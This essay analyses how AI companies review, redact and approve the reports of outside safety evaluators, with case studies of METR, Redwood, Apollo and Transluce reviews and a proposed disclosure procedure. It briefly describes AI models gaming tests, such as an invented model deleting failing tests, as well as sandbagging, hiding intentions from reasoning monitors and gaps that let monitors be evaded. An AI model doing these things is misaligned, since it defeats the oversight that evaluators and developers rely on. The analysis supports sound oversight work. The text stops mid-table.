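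The *Frontier Risk Report* also had an earlier stage that other evaluators could copy. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This order gives companies less opportunity to withhold a fact because of the argument it supports. However, any company could leave silently at any time before clearing its information. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but they cannot know whether another company took part and left.

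The company's staff then correct factual errors. If a draft reports that a monitoring system reads 40% of agents' sessions, an engineer may reply that the figure has been 60% since June and show the settings to prove it. The evaluator can also check the company's claims. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report on sabotage, it obtained more evidence for the arguments in the drafts, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

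Some comments at this stage concern presentation rather than facts. A company may say that a passage lacks context or overstates a problem, and it may be right, but it may also be asking the evaluator to make the worst finding less prominent. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. Clearer writing helps everyone, but a change in emphasis can alter what most readers remember. A useful rule is that factual corrections have to come with evidence the evaluator can check, and that the evaluator is free to ignore everything else.

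Redaction requests depend on what the contract counts as confidential. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 defined the term very broadly, covering information about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator's finding therefore became OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator made it. The definition also covered anything produced by a model that was still unreleased when the evaluator proposed to publish. Results could lose that status once the model was released, but not if OpenAI kept the model for its own use. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing terms that reflect poorly on it.

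If the evaluator thinks a request is unjustified, the two sides negotiate. The evaluator may point out that the detail is already public or too vague to help a rival, or offer a paraphrase. I expect most disputes end in a paraphrase. Someone has to decide the rest, and that person's independence matters more than anything else in the procedure.

Publication may still have to wait for a repair. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and AI evaluators can reasonably do something similar. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring ended on 11 August 2026, and they published their summary about ten weeks later, on 22 October. CNA reported that OpenAI had by then told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. Such a delay should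 apply to the details an attacker could use. A company has a much weaker case for delaying the news that its monitoring had holes, particularly if it is about to release a product that relies on that monitoring.

### Sign-off by lawyers and press officers

A technical fact-check and a legal or communications review look alike from outside, since in both the company sends back a marked-up draft, but the reviewers have different jobs. An engineer checks whether a sentence is true. A company lawyer is responsible for limiting the company's liability, and a press officer for protecting its reputation, so the lawyer or press officer may have a sound professional reason to remove a sentence that everyone agrees is true.

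An engineer reviewing the sentence "Staff reported this flaw in March, and the company released the model in April" can confirm both dates in a minute. A lawyer will notice that it shows the company knew about the flaw, which a plaintiff often has to prove. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. Any outside account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, could therefore end up in court.

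Legal and communications reviewers also tend to catch only the errors that hurt the company. A good fact-checker would correct flattering errors too, but a press officer has no reason to object when a report overpraises the company's safeguards. Even an honest legal and communications review will therefore tend to make a report more favorable to the company.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it reviewed and approved outside publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are legitimate aims, but the approval clause it published did not mention them. The clause required evaluators to submit work for "review and approval in writing" and did not stop OpenAI from refusing for other reasons, such as a lawyer's unease. METR disclosed such conditions at the time, and Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* credits METR's 2025 report with unusual openness about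 the non-disclosure agreement and legal review behind it.

Lawyers should still take part in the review because they know which documents are legally privileged and which contracts promise customers secrecy, and an evaluator may not. They could advise on whether a passage falls under an agreed ground for redaction without having the power to object that it is embarrassing. Press officers need advance notice so that they can answer questions about the report, but they can get the final text after the time for changes has passed.

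### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies should have no editorial control over the main findings that outside evaluators publish. Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. In October Reuters reported that both companies had been privately asking for much more control. Two people with knowledge of the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

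Editorial control can keep trade secrets out of a report, but it does little to stop evaluators' staff from privately taking what they learn to rivals, which companies also worry about. Other measures under discussion were better suited to that concern, such as having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

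Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. This reply confirms part of Reuters' account, since Anthropic was claiming the right to approve some evaluators' reports a month after Amodei's statement. Anthropic's reason also supports a right to redact better than a right to approve. A new evaluator may well not know which details are sensitive, but the company can remove those details without controlling the rest of the report.

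OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The approval clause it had published eleven months earlier does not fit that description, but the clause came from agreements on testing models before release, and OpenAI may have changed its approach since. The week after Reuters' story, METR and Redwood published a broad summary of their monitoring pilot, which was an exception to the disclosure practice OpenAI had described. OpenAI had received a full 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

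Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the state of the talks on 5 October, and nobody has published the draft terms. But neither company denied the central claim outright, and Reuters had seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that the companies' control of access gives them leverage over what evaluators report, and that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

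### The publication terms compared

Within weeks of the Reuters story, both companies had announced agreements with more generous terms than the ones it described.

| Agreement | Who controls the text | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic has to approve it | Anything, by withholding approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |
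| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Redacted information only | It can challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR | Information in narrow categories set in advance | It can describe redactions and judge whether they were justified |
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot (METR and Redwood) | The evaluators, for a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
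| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest. Anthropic cannot veto a report, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified as long as it does not reveal the missing information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. METR's staff are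 not supposed to see most of that material. If Anthropic keeps to those categories, it should rarely need to redact anything, and its redactions would mainly cover things METR had come across by accident or worked out for itself.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, NDTV reported, but in October it still needed approval to publish. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out how Faculty, its paid evaluator, would report findings. A first-tier report is best read as a text that Anthropic agreed to.

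Apollo's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is a good rule, but it will be hard to enforce. Damaging findings usually rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI will nearly always have an acceptable reason to redact them. Apollo could ask whether OpenAI would have wanted the same detail removed if it had supported a flattering conclusion. Sometimes OpenAI's earlier publications will answer this directly, because the company has published similar details about another model when the results were good.

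UA.News reported that Apollo can always publish its conclusions, but that OpenAI can limit the evidence that accompanies them. Apollo might therefore report signs that training rewarded subversion without being able to describe them. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo's reputation, which is considerable, because they could not check its reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. Each will list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

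Transluce has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models, and it will examine at least one such model. The ban is slightly better than case-by-case redaction, because OpenAI cannot keep the good results and remove the bad ones. It is still a serious restriction, because a large part of the case for embedding evaluators is that a model can do harm inside the company before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in released models but missed it in an internal one, it could publish only the reassuring result. Transluce should at least state the restriction next to its main conclusion, not only in the methods section.

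The announced terms do not specify what happens if OpenAI later releases the internal model. It would be sensible to let Transluce publish its results in that case, ideally on release day, when customers would find them most useful.

### Attestation

Apollo agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI also told NPR, in a story that Boise State Public Radio carried, that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they have learned informally.

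Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for three weeks in May. If Apollo has access to the system's logs, it could settle the matter without anyone's permission. It could also ask OpenAI for an attestation, and OpenAI might confirm the gap or show that the engineer had confused a test system with the real one. If OpenAI declined to answer, Apollo could not publish the engineer's remark, but it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a point about its monitoring.

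The rule protects accuracy, because people misremember details in casual conversation. It also lets employees think aloud without worrying that their guesses will appear in a report as the company's position. A formal statement carries more weight than a casual one, because a company is more accountable for signing a false statement than an engineer is for getting a date wrong.

The drawback is that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to and then decides whether to confirm what they said. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked, particularly if only two or three people could have known. Apollo would do better to search the records first and to keep its requests general, such as by asking for all periods when the monitor was off. When OpenAI attests to something, the report should present it as OpenAI's statement, not Apollo's finding.

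Much will depend on how specific Apollo can be when OpenAI refuses an attestation. Readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation." If Apollo could write "OpenAI declined to confirm whether its monitoring ran without interruption in May," readers would learn a good deal, and OpenAI might prefer to give a proper answer.

### Who settles a dispute

Transluce also has the right to take disagreements about redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings whether or not there is a dispute.

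Delivering the full report to a board is valuable because the committee can compare the two versions and see what the company's staff removed, and the staff know this when they make their requests. If the report describes a serious danger, the directors cannot later claim they were not told. This also largely meets the September open letter's request that evaluators be able to speak to a company's board without filtering. The monitoring pilot was weaker in this respect because METR and Redwood's full report went to OpenAI with no announced role for the board.

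The committee is part of the organisation whose report it would judge, though Transluce calls it an independent oversight committee. The announced terms do not give it a deadline or establish that it can overrule a redaction. A ruling that arrives after publication would help only the next evaluator. OpenAI could fix this with little effort by having the committee answer within two weeks and letting Transluce publish the result, even if it is only one line saying that the committee read the full report and agreed with the redactions.

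If METR thinks one of Anthropic's redactions is unjustified, it can say so publicly in its report. METR had already done something similar in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It had the unredacted original and assessed the redactions against four criteria, beginning with their scope. A reasoned assessment like that is much more useful to readers than a complaint. This approach requires no committee and little time, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see, and METR has to be willing to embarrass a company it works with every day. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that it had a "relatively high bar" for pushing back on redactions.

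An evaluator could have both options, public criticism and an appeal to the board. An outside arbitrator would be the obvious person to settle a dispute over a trade secret, but neither company has agreed to one. The arbitrator would need technical knowledge and the company's trust, and few people without industry ties have both.

### A model procedure

The best parts of these agreements and reports can be combined into one procedure. No company has adopted all of it, but most of the steps have a precedent.

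1. Closed list of grounds. The contract names every reason for which the company may remove something: customer data, personal privacy, privileged material, trade secrets, and details that would help an attacker. "Other non-public information" is not on the list. METR's agreement with Anthropic already uses categories set in advance.
2. Marked evidence. The evaluator marks the sentences that rest on non-public evidence, so that reviewers know where to look. METR tried to indicate such places in its review of the Opus 4.6 report.
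3. Deadline. The company has one week, as in the *Frontier Risk Report*, or two for a very long document. If it does not reply, the evaluator publishes. The company can obtain a longer wait only for an unrepaired security flaw, and that wait has an end date.
4. Named reviewers. Before the work starts, the company names an engineer to check facts, a security specialist, and a lawyer who advises only on the listed grounds. The press office receives the final text.
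5. Written reasons. Each redaction request names a ground, describes the harm that publication would do, and offers replacement wording.
6. Appeal. The evaluator can take a disputed redaction to a board committee, which has the unredacted draft and a deadline of its own.
7. Log of changes. The evaluator records every change it made after the company saw the draft, and whether it was a correction, a redaction or a change of wording. METR (2026) came close to this when it published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review with an appendix on the differences between them.
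8. Public note. The report lists the kinds of material the company removed and explains whether this affects the conclusions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato gave such a list in an online discussion, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist".

Some companies will reasonably object to the log because engineers may comment less freely if they expect every remark to be published. The evaluator could publish only the changes it made, without naming who suggested them, and keep the rest of the correspondence private.

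### One paragraph under the procedure

An invented report about a company called Northgate and its model Heron contains this paragraph:

> In the coding tasks we sampled, Heron deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code 4% of the time, up from 0.5% at an earlier checkpoint. The rise began when Northgate changed its reward formula to give speed 2.7 times the weight of correctness. An engineer told us that the team had known about the problem since May. Northgate released Heron in June.

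Northgate's engineer points out that the evaluators sampled only difficult tasks, and supplies records showing a rate of 1.5% across all coding tasks. The evaluators check the records and find that the engineer is right. The correction makes Northgate look better, but it also makes the paragraph more accurate, so they print both figures and log the change.

Northgate asks the evaluators to remove the number 2.7 because it is a trade secret that a rival could copy, and proposes "when Northgate adjusted its training" instead. The evaluators refuse because this wording also removes the cause of the problem, the most useful information in the paragraph. They offer "when Northgate began to reward speed more heavily", and Northgate accepts. Readers can still learn what went wrong without competitors learning much.

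The lawyer wants to delete the sentence about May. It does not fall under any listed ground, but it relies on a remark by one engineer, so the evaluators ask for an attestation. Northgate declines. The evaluators then search the company's records and find a bug report from May that describes the problem, so they no longer need the engineer's remark or the company's confirmation. The published version reads:

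> In difficult coding tasks, Heron deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code 4% of the time, up from 0.5% at an earlier checkpoint. Across all coding tasks the rate was 1.5%. The rise began when Northgate began to reward speed more heavily. A company bug report from May describes the problem. Northgate released Heron in June. (Northgate removed one number as a trade secret. This does not affect our conclusions.)

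If Northgate had the right to approve the text, it could have withheld the report until the sentence about May was removed, and readers would not have known. Under terms like Apollo's, it could have asked to remove the percentages as confidential evidence, leaving only a statement that Heron sometimes deleted tests. Under terms like Transluce's, the public would not have read any of the paragraph if Heron were an internal-only model.

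The procedure worked here because the evaluators could explain their finding without revealing the secret. They could not do so if Heron's design let it do part of its reasoning without writing it down, and Northgate's monitors read only the written part. Northgate's most valuable secret would then also be the reason its safeguard fails. The evaluators could write that the monitors miss some of Heron's reasoning for a reason they cannot disclose, and the board could read the full explanation. Everyone else would have to trust the evaluators, unless Northgate let a second group read the withheld explanation and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

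## What company review has changed in published reports

Outsiders can almost never compare an evaluator's draft with the published report. Most of what they know about company review comes from notes that evaluators add to their own reports. If an evaluator has given up the right to add such notes, readers can't tell what was removed. The public record therefore probably makes companies look better than it should. A company with more power over a report doesn't always remove more from it. In October 2026, Anthropic held a veto over one METR review and removed nothing from it. Sixteen days later, it had removed most of the important evidence from another, over which it had only a right to redact.

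### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, and told the public that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit, objected that ORCAA had examined only one narrow use of the software. The audit did not cover the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn the most criticism and which HireVue was dropping. Far more people presumably read the announcement than the audit, so HireVue could give a flattering impression without changing the auditor's text.

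Pymetrics scored job applicants on how they played short online games. Computer scientists at Northeastern University examined its source code to check whether it followed the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, if 50% of men pass a test, at least 40% of women should pass. The auditors found that Pymetrics applied the rule as it said it did.

The auditors described their methods in a 2021 academic paper, which was much more useful than a press release because it showed what they had tested and what they had left out, such as whether Pymetrics's hiring games picked people who were good at the job. But Pymetrics had paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The code stayed private, so readers could judge the method but not repeat the test.

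### GPT-5 and OpenAI's approval

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR published an assessment of whether the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. METR had worked with the model before its release and had seen its raw reasoning. OpenAI had also answered an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR could not test itself and needed the company to confirm. METR concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely. It also told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and that no other report on its site had required this.

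Readers therefore knew that OpenAI had agreed to every sentence, but not whether it had asked for any changes. They could check some of the results by giving the released model similar tasks, but they could not verify the checklist because METR had to leave out its details. Those details mattered because OpenAI might have known of a way to get better performance from the model that METR's tests had missed.

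### How an outside review changed Anthropic's own report

A second METR review that autumn showed that changes can go in the other direction. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The draft showed the passages Anthropic planned to redact and the text that would replace them. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October.

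METR asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist like the one for GPT-5. One question was whether training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, which can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

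This is probably the best argument in the record for letting outsiders work on a draft. An honest mistake could have produced the wrong first answer, and a reviewer who saw only the finished report would have had no particular reason to ask about it.

The exchange also made METR's review milder. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with Anthropic's report, while the published version lists 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems and that some of the remaining ones were new. This is believable, since Anthropic did revise its report, but a review softened under pressure would have shown the same drop. Because METR published both counts, readers at least know the earlier version was harsher.

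A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. METR understood, informally, that Anthropic would use this right to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions about safety. Anthropic changed nothing. An informal understanding is weak protection, though, because either side can abandon it.

Anthropic redacted parts of its own report about how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Only two kinds of removed information mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing adjusted for improvements in method) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than its predecessor. The other was some detail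 about the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

METR agreed that the estimate should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had withheld. The final report therefore states that METR received an estimate. This was a good compromise because readers know what kind of number supports the argument and who has seen it. However, METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify the figure, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed it.

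METR tried to check the checklist answers independently by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. The check was thin because METR had interviewed only one person by publication, though that person's account broadly matched the company's. METR published every question but could not publish the answers, so readers can see, for example, that it asked whether the model had ever deliberately underperformed in tests, but not what Anthropic replied.

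### Evidence a company never writes down

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 raised a different problem because it summarised non-public evidence instead of including it with redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report contained no specific redactions to comment on. The report relied heavily on the summarised evidence, which included Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the survey of how staff used the model. METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving out the full material was appropriate.

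A company can therefore avoid redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report. Judged by its number of redactions, the February report would seem more open than the one from 2025, which marked every gap. The secrecy did not stop METR from concluding that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. An evaluator can often show that an argument is weak without revealing the secret evidence behind it, but showing that an argument is strong usually requires the evidence.

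Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the strictest terms that METR has disclosed for an Anthropic review, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part. The three METR researchers described their review of this section of the August 2026 report as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes in wording and an improvement in method, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

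The review appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that METR's embedded staff could publish without its approval. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that they had started the review before the new terms and expected different terms in future. An unused veto does little harm to a published review, but readers would probably never hear of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

### The private report on OpenAI's monitoring

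The public learned even less from the exercise that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because it got only a broad summary of the 61-page report. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

If the summary does not mention a part of the monitoring system, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators did not look at it, found nothing wrong, left out a finding for lack of space, or had a finding removed by OpenAI. A redaction notice would have distinguished the last possibility from the others. Checking the summary is harder still because the evaluators examined the system as it existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked, and it had changed by the time the public read about it in October.

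To their credit, the evaluators disclosed the restriction, which warned readers not to treat the summary as complete. The work was also a pilot on an unusually sensitive subject, since a full account of how to evade a monitor would help anyone who wants to evade it. That is a reason to remove the details of an attack, but OpenAI could have done so and still let the evaluators say that details had been removed.

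### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example of heavy redaction with disclosure. It assessed whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which might produce dangerous abilities before safety work or governments were ready for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the estimate from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff numbers, Anthropic's spending on running AI agents, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews on topics agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive ones. METR called the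 access unprecedented.

METR's access had gaps. Anthropic refused a small number of requests as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) noted that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models itself, so it worked from records and interviews. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, midway through the assessment and before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis, so METR relied on the company's staff for much of its raw material.

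METR disclosed more about the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic during the project. According to Bot Mutiny, that person received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. That addresses part of the concern, though the colleague could not review every choice made along the way.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

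The public part of METR's case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the latest year brought roughly as much progress as two earlier years.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

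Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders could not have worked this out without data from inside the company.

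Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They thought AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

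### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that it had been able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, but METR described every one that mattered to its conclusions, either in the text or in a table of what it could and could not discuss.

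According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material in that table included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Withholding this material affects some conclusions much more than others.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | Benchmark growth of 1.9 times, and the results under other assumptions | The withheld measures that persuaded METR to settle on about 2 |
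| AI accounts for most of the increase | Accounts from interviews, and loose staff polls | How METR weighed AI against other causes |
| METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months | The finding, and METR's doubts about it | Nearly all the evidence on bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's August report understated the speed-up | Anthropic's public wording, quotations from the private version and METR's calculation | That the quotations represent the private version fairly |

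The published evidence on its own gives good reason to think that Anthropic had sped up, but the public benchmark results alone give little reason to prefer a figure of 2 to one of 1.5. The finding on bottlenecks is the hardest to check and perhaps the most important, because bottlenecks affect whether progress will keep getting faster. METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

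According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions because the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

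The argument is strongest for the estimates of algorithmic progress. Rivals would benefit from knowing which kinds of improvement had worked, and if AI development is already moving too fast, helping them would do real harm. The argument is weaker for forecasts, because a prediction of how well a future model will score may push competitors to hurry but does not tell them how to build one. Anthropic's reason also covers nearly everything a company would want to hide for commercial reasons, so nobody outside can tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

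In 2025 METR said it thought Anthropic's redactions were justified. This time it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, as Brinsa observed. The assessment began before the terms for METR's embedded staff, which allow METR to judge redactions publicly, and McCandlish described the two projects as separate. A report under the new terms, which also narrow the grounds for redaction, should show whether METR's verdict changes when it is free to give one.

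### The understated August report

METR's other publication that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what an outsider can learn by comparing the public and private versions of a document. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version, and Brinsa compared the wording of the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

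Anthropic's public statement matched the company's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

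The wording mattered because Anthropic requires further precautions once AI speeds up research beyond set thresholds. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the same right to redact non-public information from this review and could have argued that its private estimate was confidential, but it let METR publish the criticism and enough of the private wording to support it. This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic was not using redaction simply to hide embarrassing findings, and it fits McCandlish's statement that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. It does not settle whether all the redactions in the longer assessment were necessary, since a company could sensibly accept an embarrassing sentence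 about August while withholding information about what comes next.

### What a redaction notice gives readers

A notice shows readers how much of a report they can check. METR's notice in the *Frontier Risk Report* was reassuring, but in its November notice METR warned that most of the best evidence was missing. Without these notices, readers might have thought the November report was better supported, because METR had spent months inside a single company. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

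The November notice also identified material that people with more power than ordinary readers could request. Mowshowitz urged the US Congress to obtain the full report and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A legislator who knows that METR saw forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress can request those documents specifically, whereas a legislator relying on the summary of the OpenAI monitoring exercise would know only that a longer report existed.

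Disclosure also makes heavy redaction embarrassing. McCandlish had to explain Anthropic's decision in public, and news stories covered the secrecy. That probably restrains companies a little, but it did not stop Anthropic from removing most of the key evidence. A company that values its secrets enough will accept brief criticism to protect them.

A redaction notice does not let readers weigh the evidence for themselves. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together, so another capable team might have read the same documents and settled on 1.5.

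An evaluator might see three confidential measures of a company's speed-up that come out at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, or at 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8. Both sets average 2.0, so the evaluator could write the same conclusion and the same notice for each, although the second set is much weaker evidence. A better notice would state how many measures were withheld, which way each one pointed, and how closely they agreed. A rival could learn little about how to build a model from reading that two of the three measures suggested a slower pace than the benchmarks did. Anthropic might object that even this reveals too much, but it would then have to explain what harm the extra sentence could do.

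A notice about deleted text also does not show what the evaluator never received, so METR's account of the dropped computing check was as important as its redaction table. If METR had listed only the redactions, readers would have had no reason to suspect that a question about safety work had been dropped from the project.

The most direct remedy would be to let a second evaluator, with no ties to METR, read the full 100 pages and publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust one more group with its secrets, but would not have to reveal them to its rivals. A date for restoring the redacted passages would also help, in line with the September 2026 open letter's request that redactions be limited in time. Anthropic's own argument supports setting one, because information about how it sped up its research in 2026 will be much less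 useful to a competitor in 2028.

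## Pressure on evaluators and on employees who talk to them

An evaluator that depends on a company may choose the gentler of two defensible sentences and barely notice doing so. A redaction notice won't show that choice, or anything the evaluator left out before the company saw a draft, because it covers only what the company removed.

### When softening a finding pays

A short formula describes the incentive. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real values. Softening a finding pays when

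*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is how much a blunt report raises the evaluator's chance of losing access, and *V* is the value of that access. The chance that somebody discovers the softening is *q*, and *C* is the evaluator's resulting loss of reputation, staff and funding.

Suppose a blunt report makes the company 20 percentage points more likely to end the relationship, and the access is worth $2 million to the evaluator. Softening the report is then worth $400,000. If there is a 5% chance that someone discovers this, and discovery would cost the evaluator $5 million, the expected cost is $250,000, so the evaluator gains $150,000 on average by softening the report. For each safeguard, the table changes one of these numbers by an invented amount.

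| Safeguard | Term it changes | Gain from softening | Expected cost of softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $400,000 | $250,000 |
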